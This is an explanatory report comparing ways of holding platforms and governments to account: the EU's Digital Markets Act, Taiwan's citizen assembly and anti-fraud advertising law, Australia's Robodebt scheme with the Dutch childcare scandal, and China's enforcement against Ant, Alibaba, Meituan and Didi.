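AWS has about 28% of the world cloud market and Azure has 21%, according to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026). Many independent AI companies run their models on these services, so a supplier of personal AI may depend on a company that sells a rival product. AWS and Azure have until June 2027 to comply with duties that include making it easier to move data to another provider. But Kirkwood notes that few of the Act's other duties suit cloud services, and the Commission is still investigating whether the Act needs new ones. Amazon plans to appeal, and Microsoft objects that the Commission left out Google Cloud, according to *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026).

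### American antitrust cases

The United States has no equivalent federal law, so its government has to sue companies one at a time and prove that each broke general competition law. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and a court ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta banned exclusive deals to distribute Google's search engine and ordered the company to share some search data with competitors. He did not require Google to sell Chrome, stop paying to be the default search engine, or show choice screens. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

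The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lost its case against Meta. It wanted Meta to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, which the company had bought in 2012 and 2014. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had failed to show that Meta was still a monopoly, since the company now competed with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

Meta must get Europeans' consent to combine their data whether or not it is a monopoly, because the Act's duties depend on a company's size and importance to other businesses. This makes it easier for the EU to act before a market has changed, but also easier to restrict a company that faces strong competition. American courts require more proof before they intervene, which better protects companies from mistaken regulation but makes their users wait longer for a remedy.

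The European Commission argues that achieving the Digital Markets Act's results through separate competition cases would have taken more time and money. The Commission is judging its own law, but the American lawsuit against Google took five years to produce remedies, which supports its argument. The Act's advantage is smaller than this suggests, however, because the Commission must still investigate a gatekeeper that ignores a general rule, and the gatekeeper can then appeal.

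### Costs, delays and disappointing results

Companies and users complain that the Act has delayed new features in Europe. Euronews' *The EU’s DMA* (2026) mentions these delays alongside the fines and "unclear benefits". Apple, for example, released its Apple Intelligence features on iPhones in the United States in October 2024 but not in the EU until the following spring, and blamed the Act's interoperability rules. Giving other companies deep access to a phone creates security risks, and the Act allows necessary and proportionate measures to deal with them. Apple also had an interest in making the law unpopular, so its explanation is not neutral evidence, but the delay was a loss for customers whoever caused it.

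Gatekeepers also say that compliance is expensive. The Commission agrees, but says the costs fall on a few very large companies and should decline as they design new products with the rules in mind. It gives no total cost to compare with the benefits. The rules also slightly inconvenience users, who face extra screens and changed menus.

There is stronger evidence that enforcement is too slow. By April 2026, two years after the duties took effect, the Commission had completed only three of its seven investigations into possible breaches. Many of those it consulted wanted faster and firmer action, and some accused gatekeepers of following the rules only on paper. Small developers have to spend heavily to use their rights. Between May and December 2025, Apple received 102 requests for access to device features, and its latest compliance report lists solutions for 22 requests. Google received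 57 public requests and had released nothing in response.

Critics also complain that the Act helps competitors instead of users. Some of its duties are meant to help competitors, and a few have failed to do even that. A study by Pape and Rossi, cited by Akesson and colleagues, found little evidence that rival map services gained visitors after Google changed its map results to comply. The complaint is weakest for data consent, where many people have made a choice that companies did not previously offer them. It is stronger for the provisions on portability and messaging, which few people have used.

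### Who can correct the Commission?

Gatekeepers can contest a designation before it takes effect and challenge any Commission decision in the EU's courts. ByteDance lost a case over its designation in 2024 and appealed to a higher court. In July 2026, Apple lost its challenge to the Act's application to its iPhone operating system and App Store, as Digital Journal's *Apple loses challenge against EU digital competition rules* (2026) reported. The courts can restrain the Commission, but so far they have not prevented it from enforcing the Act.

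Ordinary users have fewer options. They can complain to the Commission, but it decides which cases to pursue. They can also sue a gatekeeper in a national court. Few individuals could afford to do this alone, but the Act lets consumer organisations bring collective actions. Users have no equivalent of the panel that heard Joani Reisen's appeal.

The Commission enforces the Act mainly through ongoing talks with gatekeepers and the businesses affected. Talks can bring quicker changes than a lawsuit, but they favour companies that can afford to send lawyers and engineers to every meeting, which could lead to regulatory capture. Gatekeepers must publish annual compliance reports and answer questions at public workshops, and consumer groups such as the European Consumer Organisation have used the consultations to press for stricter enforcement. Many of those consulted still wanted the Commission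 to be more open about how it reaches its decisions.

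## Taiwan's citizen assembly on fraudulent online advertising

Taiwan's government consulted citizens before it tightened its rules for platforms, whereas ordinary Europeans have little say in how the Commission enforces the Digital Markets Act. On 23 March 2024, 447 people spent an afternoon in small online groups discussing how large platforms should deal with AI-generated falsehoods. By the end of July, Taiwan had an anti-fraud law that makes platforms check who their advertisers are and remove scam advertisements within 24 hours of an official notice. The official record supports a smaller role for the assembly in creating the law than its admirers often claim.

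### Famous names and fake investments

Many of the scams used well-known people to promote fake investments. In 2023 criminals used the names of Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Sophie Chang, whose husband founded the chipmaker TSMC, according to the Taipei Times (2023). Generative AI made such scams easier, because scammers could fake a celebrity's picture or voice. Telecom and online fraud reached a record of more than 20,000 cases that year, according to *政府防制電信網路詐欺之對策與檢討*, a review by the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog. The watchdog partly blamed laws that had not kept up with the internet.

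Meta had a financial reason to move slowly. About 18% of its advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke at least one of its rules against false advertising or banned products, according to company documents seen by Reuters and reported in Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026).

The government had begun to act before it consulted the public. By October 2023, platforms had to remove suspected investment scams within 24 hours of a police notice or pay NT$120,000 (about $3,700). They also had to verify anyone advertising financial products. Meta asked for more time and got it, but officials were still dissatisfied months later.

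### How the assembly worked

The Ministry of Digital Affairs used 111, the government's official number, to text 200,000 random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid responses. The organisers then selected people to match the population by gender, age and region. They also recruited about 50 digital-industry workers through companies and online networks, according to the ministry's *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*.

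The participants were less representative of Taiwan's population than Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, has claimed. In a speech recorded by Tang's public archive, Tang called them "statistically the same as the wider polity." About 88% of participants had at least a college degree, and 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with 54% of Taiwan's workforce. Fewer than 1% of the people contacted responded, and those who did may have cared more about the subject than most.

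The participants met in 44 groups of about ten. Each group watched short videos, held two discussions and chose two questions for a panel of academics. Participants could also consult a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Software developed at Stanford University handled much of the moderation by giving people turns, limiting their speaking time, encouraging quieter members and producing live transcripts. Participants rated the discussion 8.1 out of 10 for equality but only 7.0 for its coverage of the important issues.

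In Tang's account, participants had to persuade the nine others at their table before an idea could go further. The ministry's support figures instead come from surveys, taken before and after the discussion, in which 436 participants rated proposals the organisers had drafted. The table compares some of the results with the law that followed.

| Proposal in the survey | Support before | Support after | Closest rule in the 2024 law |
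|---|---|---|---|
| Require labels on AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% | Advertisements must disclose AI-generated images of people |
| Suspend users who seriously break information standards | 91.8% | 86.9% | Platforms must suspend advertisers who run scams |
| Heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI harms information integrity | 89.9% | 85.5% | Fines for failing to deal with scam advertisements |
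| Make platforms disclose their algorithms | 83.1% | 55.6% | None, though platforms must publish yearly anti-fraud reports |
| Have an independent citizens' group oversee fact-checking | 83.7% | 79.4% | None |

Support for most proposals fell but remained high. The large drop for disclosing algorithms suggests that people reconsidered their views, perhaps after hearing about the drawbacks. The survey was less useful on the organisers' first question, whether to rely on platforms or the government. After the assembly, 85% agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility and 86% agreed that the government should, so most people must have agreed with both.

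These figures come only from the ministry and its partners. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) repeats several of them but adds no independent measurement. The ministry also reported no comparison group that answered both surveys without taking part, so it is hard to tell how much the discussion itself changed people's minds.

The groups' own questions were often sharper than the prepared proposals. Participants asked how Taiwan could make foreign companies pay, whether fines would exceed the profits from breaking the rules, and how a government could judge content without suppressing free speech. All three questions became important once the law took effect.

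### Did the assembly produce the law?

The cabinet approved its anti-fraud package on 9 May 2024, less than seven weeks after the assembly, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024). The legislature passed the main act on 12 July. The assembly could have influenced the legislation, but the two dealt with different subjects. Tang says the government convened the assembly to respond to scam advertisements, but its official subject was "information integrity", and none of the four topics listed by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* mentioned advertising.

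In *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly*, the ministry promised only to use the results as "important references" for AI policy. Its later report said that the results corresponded to the cabinet's draft, which is weaker than saying that they shaped it.

Some of the law's main ideas also predated the assembly. The government already had the 24-hour deadline and advertiser verification for financial products. Before the 2024 law passed, PDIS, Tang's former office, published an undated speech in which Tang described an existing rule that made platforms liable for victims' losses if they ignored a warning. The new requirement to label AI-generated images of people most closely matches something participants supported, but no public record shows that it came from them.

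The anti-fraud bills would probably have passed without the assembly. No party had a majority in the legislature, yet the bills passed within two months with little debate, which the Taipei Times (2024) took as a sign of broad agreement and public anger about fraud. Legislators' fear of losing voters would explain much of this agreement. The assembly may still have reassured officials that the public would accept strict rules for platforms, even in a country that values internet freedom.

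### What platforms now have to do

The law covers Google, LINE, Meta and TikTok. If a scammer wants to promote a fake fund on Facebook using an AI-generated video of Jensen Huang, Meta first has to verify the advertiser and whoever is paying. The advertisement must identify them and disclose that the video is AI-generated. If the police report the advertisement as a scam, Meta has 24 hours to remove or block it. Meta must also give the police the advertiser's details and suspend the account, as Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* explains.

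A platform that misses the deadline faces a fine of NT$500,000 to NT$10 million (about $16,000 to $300,000), or up to NT$100 million in serious cases. If it still does not comply, officials can convene an expert panel and order internet providers to slow or block its service. The fines are lower for failing to verify or identify an advertiser.

Victims gained a legal claim they could bring themselves. If Meta ignored the notice and someone then lost money to the fake fund, Meta would share liability with the scammer, who may be impossible to find. The law, as published in the presidential gazette (總統府公報), also lets fraud victims sue without paying court fees in advance and choose a few people to sue on behalf of the rest. These rules address the cost and coordination problems that discourage people from challenging a large company, but a victim still has to show that the platform broke its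 duties.

### Fewer scams, or scams somewhere else?

Taiwan has only 23 million people, but it made Meta verify its advertisers. According to the documents seen by Reuters, regulators threatened to fine the company $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan and that leaving would be cheaper than disobeying. The company hurried to comply before the deadline.

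The fines that followed were much smaller than the threat. In May 2025 the ministry fined Meta NT$1 million over two advertisements that did not disclose who was behind them. The next month it added NT$15 million (about $500,000) for 23 more cases, according to the Taipei Times (2025). That is about $22,000 per case. In August 2026 it imposed two fines of NT$5 million each, one over the disclosure of AI-generated images and the other over the handling of scam advertisements. Meta replied that it had dealt with more than 99% of reported links within 24 hours, according to 三立新聞網's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*.

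Opposition legislators want tougher enforcement. In September 2026 they said that fraud had cost people in Taiwan NT$164.3 billion (more than $5 billion) in two years and that 90% of scam advertisements appeared on Meta's platforms, according to 三立新聞網's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*. Their figure for the average fine, NT$31,000 per case, is below the legal minimum for a single fine, so they probably divided the total fines among many advertisements that the ministry had not fined separately.

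There is good evidence that the rules reduced scam advertising, but it is unclear by how much. The ministry told Reuters that advertisements for investment scams had fallen by 96% and those impersonating people by 94%. Meta's tests in places that required verification found an immediate reduction of up to 29%. Both could be correct, because the ministry's figures cover a longer period and several other measures, including its own AI scanner and a website where anyone can report a scam, but the ministry and Meta each had an interest in the result.

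A reporter's experiment provides some independent support. The reporter set out to buy about $300 worth of scam advertisements from Meta but could not aim them at Taiwan or Singapore because of verification rules there, according to the Taipei Times (2025). The platforms' removal figures are less informative, because a high number could mean better policing or more scams. Meta, for example, removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs.

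Some of the harm moved abroad. When Meta blocked an unverified advertisement in Taiwan, its system showed the advertisement more often to people in other countries, and the company recovered much of the lost revenue. This creates a collective action problem, since each government can protect its own citizens in ways that shift some of the harm to other countries. Europe has separate rules for platforms but has not solved the problem either. In December 2026 the European Commission found millions of deceptive advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, according to CNA's *EU says Meta failing to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads* (2026).

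### The risk to users

The law also gives the state powers it could misuse. In urgent fraud cases, police and other authorities can order internet providers to block a website without first convening the expert panel. In December 2025 the interior ministry used this power to order a one-year block on the Chinese social media app Xiaohongshu, which it linked to more than 1,700 fraud cases. Opposition politicians called this censorship. The participants who had asked how the government would protect free speech were right to be concerned.

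People whose accounts are wrongly suspended have little protection. The law exempts platforms from paying for damage they cause while carrying out its anti-fraud measures, which encourages them to suspend accounts when in doubt. In June 2026 Meta wrongly suspended accounts in Taiwan and had restored nearly 90% of them by the afternoon of 17 June, according to Focus Taiwan's *90 percent of suspended social media accounts restored* (2026). Anti-fraud checks may not have caused the error, but the case shows why users need a quick way to appeal. In the assembly's final survey, 82% wanted platforms to offer a simple channel for reports and appeals.

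### What happened to vTaiwan

Taiwan had tried a more open kind of consultation a decade earlier. In 2014 students occupied the legislature for more than three weeks over a trade agreement with China. Afterwards a government minister, Jaclyn Tsai, asked a community of volunteer programmers that included Tang to help the public discuss new laws. They created vTaiwan, which combined online discussion with meetings between officials, companies and citizens.

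Its best-known case, in 2015, concerned Uber, whose drivers were competing with taxis but had no taxi licences. Participants used Polis, software that lets people write short statements and vote on one another's, but not reply. Polis groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that appeal to every group. Supporters and opponents of Uber agreed on several points, including that the government should use the dispute to make taxis as good as Uber. The government adopted much of this in 2016, with rules that let taxis take bookings through apps.

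Uber suspended its service in February 2017 after the legislature sharply raised the fines for unlicensed transport, and returned two months later using licensed rental-car companies. As with Meta, consulting citizens helped show what people would accept, but the company changed its behaviour only when breaking the law became too expensive.

By 2018 vTaiwan's organisers had counted 26 consultations, about 80% of which had led to government action. But ministries could choose which issues to submit and could ignore the results. Jason Hsu, an opposition legislator who had helped to establish vTaiwan, considered this its main weakness. Volunteers had less reason to give their time when ministries didn't have to respond, and use of vTaiwan declined. The government's own petition site, Join, guarantees an official reply to any petition with 5,000 signatures, though the reply can be a refusal.

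### Can assemblies keep a government responsive?

Assemblies have an advantage against capture by industry, because a company can get to know a minister over several years but can't lobby citizens before a random draw has chosen them. Members also don't need campaign donations or a job in the industry afterwards. Companies could still try to influence whoever writes the questions and chooses the experts. The Stanford team that co-organised Taiwan's assembly has also run public forums with Meta. There is no sign that this affected the results, but it is a reason to have an independent body check the materials.

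Who sets the agenda matters at least as much as random selection. The 2024 participants were more representative than vTaiwan's volunteers, but vTaiwan let people add their own statements to the vote. A government that writes every proposal can leave out the ones it fears. In the German-speaking region of Belgium, a permanent council of citizens chosen by lot picks the topics for new assemblies, and the regional parliament must debate the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any of them.

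Making an assembly's decisions binding would be harder to justify. Taiwan's 447 participants could not claim to decide for 23 million people, who had not chosen them and could not vote them out. One solution is to give all voters the final say, as Ireland's government did in 2018 when it followed an assembly's advice and held a referendum on abortion. Relying on a promise is risky, as in France, where President Emmanuel Macron said he would pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but his government then weakened or dropped many of them.

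Taiwan's experience also depended partly on Tang, a programmer and activist who had worked on vTaiwan before joining the government. Tang left office in May 2024, before the anti-fraud law passed. Later ministers have continued to enforce the law, so it did not need an unusual minister to survive. But no law required the next minister to hold another assembly, so that decision was left to the minister.

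After the discussion, the share of participants who felt that their opinion mattered in their community rose by 17 percentage points to 61%. An assembly can tell a government what informed citizens want, but it does not give the government a reason to act on it. Taiwan's leaders had that reason in 2024 because angry voters could remove them. If AI weakened citizens' other means of pressure, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, a government could keep holding assemblies and ignore their recommendations.

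## Australia's Robodebt scheme

From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded money from about half a million people without a legal basis. It did so using an old power, the recovery of overpaid benefits. The scheme ran for years even though Australia had free elections, independent courts, a critical press and a system of appeal tribunals that other countries admired.

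### A yearly total divided by 26

In Australia, people's benefits depend on what they earn each fortnight. Claimants report their earnings to Centrelink, the benefits agency, while employers report each worker's earnings for the year to the tax office. Centrelink had long compared the two sets of records to find people who had under-reported. Because a mismatch can have an innocent cause, staff investigated before demanding money, and they could handle about 20,000 cases a year.

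Robodebt replaced most of that investigation with the assumption that a claimant earned the same amount every fortnight. Unless the claimant supplied other evidence, the system divided their yearly earnings evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a single woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December 2012, then lost her job. For the next 13 fortnights she received Newstart Allowance, the main unemployment benefit, and correctly reported that she earned nothing. The system would have averaged her yearly total of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights when she had no work.

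Newstart was then worth about A$495 a fortnight. A claimant could earn A$62 without losing any of it. The benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned between A$62 and A$250, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that.

| Each fortnight on benefit | Her real earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$94 + A$450 = A$544 |
| Benefit due | A$495 | A$0 |
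| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$495 |
| Apparent debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$6,435 |

The system would therefore ask her to repay all of her benefit, although the government had paid her exactly what she was due.

Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, an expert who reported to the later public inquiry, wrote on Austaxpolicy that many claimants do not work standard full-time hours. Students were especially likely to get an inaccurate result, because the academic year does not match the tax year. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In its 2014 analysis, just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

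### Claimants had to disprove the debt

An online version of the scheme began in July 2016 and could send about 20,000 notices a week. Claimants received a letter about a mismatch, with a request to confirm or correct their earnings on a website. Anyone who disagreed had to find payslips or bank statements, some of them older than the records the tax office asks people to keep. If a claimant did not respond, the system could use the average and raise a debt.

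The government is supposed to prove that a person owes it money. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, concludes that the scheme unlawfully reversed this burden of proof and left the government with no real evidence for the debts. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of people did not respond to the department, far more than its budget plans had assumed. Responding was also difficult because the letters did not explain the basis of the debts (UTS, 2023). The woman in the example would have had to work out that the system had averaged her earnings before she could explain why that was wrong.

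The government also had strong powers to collect the money. In late 2016 Parliament abolished the six-year time limit on recovering benefit debts and allowed officials to stop some debtors from leaving the country. In 2017 Centrelink took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, according to Michael West Media's *Grossly disappointing* (2026).

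After a public outcry in early 2017, the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, required a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. The department also paused averaging until August for people who had not completed the process. The manual step could not make the debts accurate, because averaging produces the same errors when a person does it.

Carney puts the final count at 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, which required the government to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. An earlier Senate report, *Accountability and justice*, gives a similar sum but estimates that the debts affected about 433,000 people. The government pursued some 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

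The scheme failed even as a way to save money. In its 2015 budget, the government predicted savings of A$1.5 billion. By September 2019 it had spent A$606 million to recover A$785 million, most of which it later had to return.

### The warnings

In 2014 a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Social Services told Human Services that the plan would require a change in the law. Human Services then removed the references to averaging from its proposal and assured Cabinet that it would not change how it assessed income.

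A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later found that this wording was likely to mislead ministers who did not know the proposal's history. It also found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. He knew of the earlier advice that the law had to change, but did not ask why the new proposal contradicted it.

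Ministers wanted savings, and officials were anxious to provide them. Morrison presented himself as a "welfare cop", and at the 2016 election the governing coalition promised further savings from pursuing overpayments. The coalition won that election and another in 2019, while the scheme was running. The electoral incentive worked against claimants, although fear of losing votes should encourage a democratic government to protect its citizens. Claimants were a minority of voters, and ministers told everyone else that the government was recovering taxpayers' money from the undeserving, though the Royal Commission heard that welfare fraud was minuscule.

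Some staff tried to stop the harm. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned in early 2016 that the process did not gather enough information to calculate debts properly, and a year later she wrote to the head of the department. Kulveit and colleagues worry that automation will remove officials who use their own judgement. Taylor was such an official, but her superiors did not engage with her concerns.

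In January 2017 the department's acting head asked for legal advice on averaging. The ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, was examining Robodebt at the time. The Royal Commission found that the department's permanent head had work on the advice stopped, out of concern that the ombudsman might learn that the scheme was unlawful. According to the Commission, the two departments deceived the ombudsman's office. The ombudsman's report in April 2017 recommended clearer letters and more help with evidence, but did not establish that the method was illegal.

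By July 2017 Tudge knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families considered the scheme a factor. The Royal Commission criticised him for not ordering a full review. It also found that he had abused his power by using information about claimants in the media to discourage criticism. Press coverage had exposed the scheme's faults, but people who spoke to journalists risked having the government discuss their cases publicly.

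### Why the tribunal's rulings changed so little

Claimants could appeal for free to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace an official's decision with its own. In 2017 the tribunal began ruling that averaging alone could not establish a debt. Carney is not a neutral observer, because he made some of the early rulings as a tribunal member, but the courts and the Royal Commission later agreed with him about the law.

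Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The department rejected the tribunal's reasoning and continued to use averages, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The tribunal did not routinely publish first-level decisions on benefits, and the government did not appeal to the second level, which would have made the cases public. Other claimants therefore had little chance of learning that the tribunal had already ruled against the method. Even Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read an important 2017 ruling against the debts, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

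Few people reached the tribunal. Claimants first had to complete an internal review, and Carney calculates that about one debt in 2,000, or roughly 400 of the 794,000, reached outside review. Nobody knows how many people gave up after an internal review, because the department did not label Robodebt cases in its files.

A good personal AI representative could have compared a claimant's payslips with the debt, noticed the averaging and drafted an appeal in minutes. If 100 times as many people had appealed, the department might have found the scheme too expensive to run. But the department could also have conceded every appeal and kept collecting from everyone else. Changing the method required someone with power over the department, because the tribunal could only correct individual debts.

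### The courts and the Royal Commission

Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, took the government to the Federal Court. In November 2019, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, the government agreed to orders declaring that the averaged debt was unlawful. It then promised to stop raising debts without further evidence, and in May 2020 it scrapped the scheme and said it would refund 470,000 debts.

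The government also settled a class action in November 2020, agreeing to repay A$751 million and provide A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. The claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024, after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The Federal Court approved the new settlement in June 2026. People who chose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, but those who asked for an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

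The Royal Commission began only after the Coalition had lost the 2022 election to a party that had promised an inquiry. Its 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Royal Commission also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first decided not to investigate them. SBS News' *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog* reports that the anti-corruption commission thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence.

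The National Anti-Corruption Commission reversed its decision not to investigate and opened an investigation in April 2025. In March 2026 it found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, Mark Withnell intentionally misled Social Services officials while preparing the 2015 proposal, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. The commission referred neither to prosecutors, because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal court and the other evidence was too weak. SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission cleared the remaining four people, including Morrison, and blamed the departments for his failure to recognise misleading advice.

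Australia's institutions eventually corrected the government. A state-funded lawyer sued the state and won, the government obeyed the court, and a public inquiry obtained internal emails that ministers and officials would have preferred to keep private. These outcomes, which claimants in a dictatorship could not expect, are good evidence that independent courts and publicly funded lawyers are worth having.

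But the correction came five years after the first legal warning and more than two years after the tribunal's early rulings. In the meantime, people lost savings, and some died. Carney points out that Australian courts were once much faster. In 1977, before most of the modern appeal system existed, the High Court ruled within months on a policy that denied unemployment benefit to school leavers over the summer.

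The correction also depended on the scheme being illegal. If the government had followed the 2014 advice and persuaded Parliament to allow averaging, the same false debts might have been lawful, and the Amato case might have failed. Carney doubts that, under the system of the time, anything short of a change of government would have ended a legal scheme that was otherwise identical to Robodebt.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

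The Netherlands had a similar scandal in which harsh rules were a large part of the problem. From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud or made them repay far more than their mistakes justified. Parents who could not prove they had paid a small part of the childcare costs themselves could lose the whole year's benefit. If a family had received €10,000 and could not account for €500, the authority could demand all €10,000.

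From 2013 the authority also used a risk-scoring model to select applications for closer examination. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which exposed foreign parents to more checks. The model influenced whom officials examined but did not calculate the debts. The officials then applied rules that turned small errors into ruinous bills. Officials handled these cases themselves, unlike most Robodebt notices in 2016, but they had little freedom to be lenient and often treated parents as suspects.

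Dutch parents also had less success with appeals, because the country's highest administrative court supported the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Maarten Bouwmeester, whose work Carney cites, attributes such failures to secrecy, complicated appeal procedures, a lack of legal aid and strong political pressure to make welfare conditional.

Journalists and a few persistent members of parliament eventually exposed the scandal. After a parliamentary inquiry condemned it, the Dutch government resigned in January 2021. Two months later, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the election and he stayed in office. As in Australia, most voters had never received one of the demands.

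### What protects people now

Australia replaced its appeals tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal in October 2024. The new tribunal's leaders can refer a widespread problem to the department responsible, which has three months to report what it has done. Senior members can also issue rulings that other members must consider. These changes should make it much harder for a department to lose case after case in private, but they don't guarantee that it will fix the problem.

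The first referral concerned another error in assigning earnings to fortnights. The department suspended debt recovery fairly quickly after the old tribunal ruled against it in 2024. The Administrative Review Council, a revived body that can investigate such problems, declined to hold an inquiry. The new arrangements did not detect a different failure, in which an automated system unlawfully cancelled some people's unemployment payments from April 2022 for not meeting its requirements. The department found the fault itself and only then paused the cancellations.

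Claimants also need to know that a computer has made a decision about them. From 10 December 2026, privacy law requires government agencies to disclose in their privacy policies when they use computer programs to make decisions that significantly affect people. Carney notes that agencies still do not have to explain how the programs work. A separate policy requires departments to publish statements about their use of AI, but a February 2026 evaluation found that many had not followed it properly.

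The lack of an explanation could matter more with newer technology. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, so anyone who knew the formula and had a set of payslips could prove the mistake. A machine-learning model might make fewer mistakes than averaging did, but a claimant would find it much harder to show why it had wrongly classified them as a risk.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, publication of the rules and algorithms behind them, and a body to audit them. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations at least in principle but rejected a further proposal to end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents. If the government put the details of another scheme in Cabinet documents, the public could not obtain them through a freedom of information request.

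An April 2026 opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) complained that neither the legal framework nor the audit body existed. It said that claimants who win an appeal against an automated assessment are only reassessed by the same system, and that no human makes the final decision. If that is right, these claimants have less protection in one respect than Robodebt's victims had, because the old tribunal could cancel a debt.

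European data protection law gives people in the Netherlands some protection, because since 2018 it has restricted significant decisions made entirely by computer. That rule is less useful when a model only selects cases for an official to examine, as in the childcare scandal.

Governments may also refuse to repair a system because too much depends on it. The computer system for Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, sometimes counted two monthly wages in one month because of when employers paid them. Claimants' benefits then rose and fell sharply even though their pay had not changed. Carney reports that the government refused to change the system's general design after adverse findings, arguing that a rebuild would cost too much.

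## China's control of its technology companies

China's leaders can make even the largest technology companies obey within days, and no Chinese court could make those leaders stop, as a court in Australia eventually did with the government there. Between November 2020 and July 2022, the Chinese government stopped one company's record share sale, fined two others for abusing their market power, and punished a fourth that had listed in New York. China is therefore a good case for seeing what individuals gain when a state can clearly control its companies.

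### From Ant to Didi

Ant Group runs Alipay, a payment app with about a billion users. By 2020 it also arranged loans for hundreds of millions of people. In October that year its founder, Jack Ma, harshly criticised China's regulators in public (Stanway and Murdoch, 2021, *China fines Alibaba record $2.75 billion for anti-monopoly violations*). Ant was about to raise more than $34 billion by selling shares to the public for the first time, in what would have been the world's largest initial public offering. Regulators halted the offering in early November, two days before trading was due to start.

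The timing suggests retaliation, but regulators also had a financial reason to act. Ant kept only about 2% of the loans on its own books, so banks would have borne most of the losses if borrowers had stopped paying.

The competition regulator then turned to Alibaba, the online shopping company that Ma had also founded. Alibaba had made merchants promise not to sell on competing sites. China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids dominant companies from imposing such restrictions without good reason, as Mondaq's *Alibaba Fined 18.2 Billion Yuan for Monopoly* explains. In April 2021 the regulator fined Alibaba 4% of its 2019 sales in China, according to CMS's *SAMR Imposed Record Fine on Alibaba for Abuse of Dominant Position* (2021). Alibaba had 60 days to appeal, according to JURIST's *China fines Alibaba $2.75 billion in nation's largest antitrust penalty* (2021), but it accepted the fine on the day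 it was issued. Apple and Meta, by contrast, appealed against their European fines.

Three days after the decision, officials summoned 34 large internet companies and gave them a month to correct any bad practices. The companies also had to promise publicly to obey the law, according to Slaughter and May's *Record-breaking antitrust fine*.

In October 2021 the regulator fined the food delivery company Meituan for similar conduct. Restaurants had paid Meituan deposits, which it could keep if they also used a competitor. The fine was 3% of Meituan's domestic sales, though the law allowed up to 10%, and Caixin Global's *China Fines Meituan $533 Million to End Antitrust Probe* (2021) called it relatively lenient.

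The case against Didi, a ride-hailing company, was about data and national security. Didi listed its shares in New York in June 2021, reportedly after ignoring official warnings to wait, and the Cyberspace Administration of China began a review within days. A year later the agency found that Didi had broken laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (2022) translates the decision, which covers 107 million items of passengers' facial recognition data and almost 12 million screenshots from people's phones. The agency also accused Didi of "feigning compliance" and kept its findings on national security secret.

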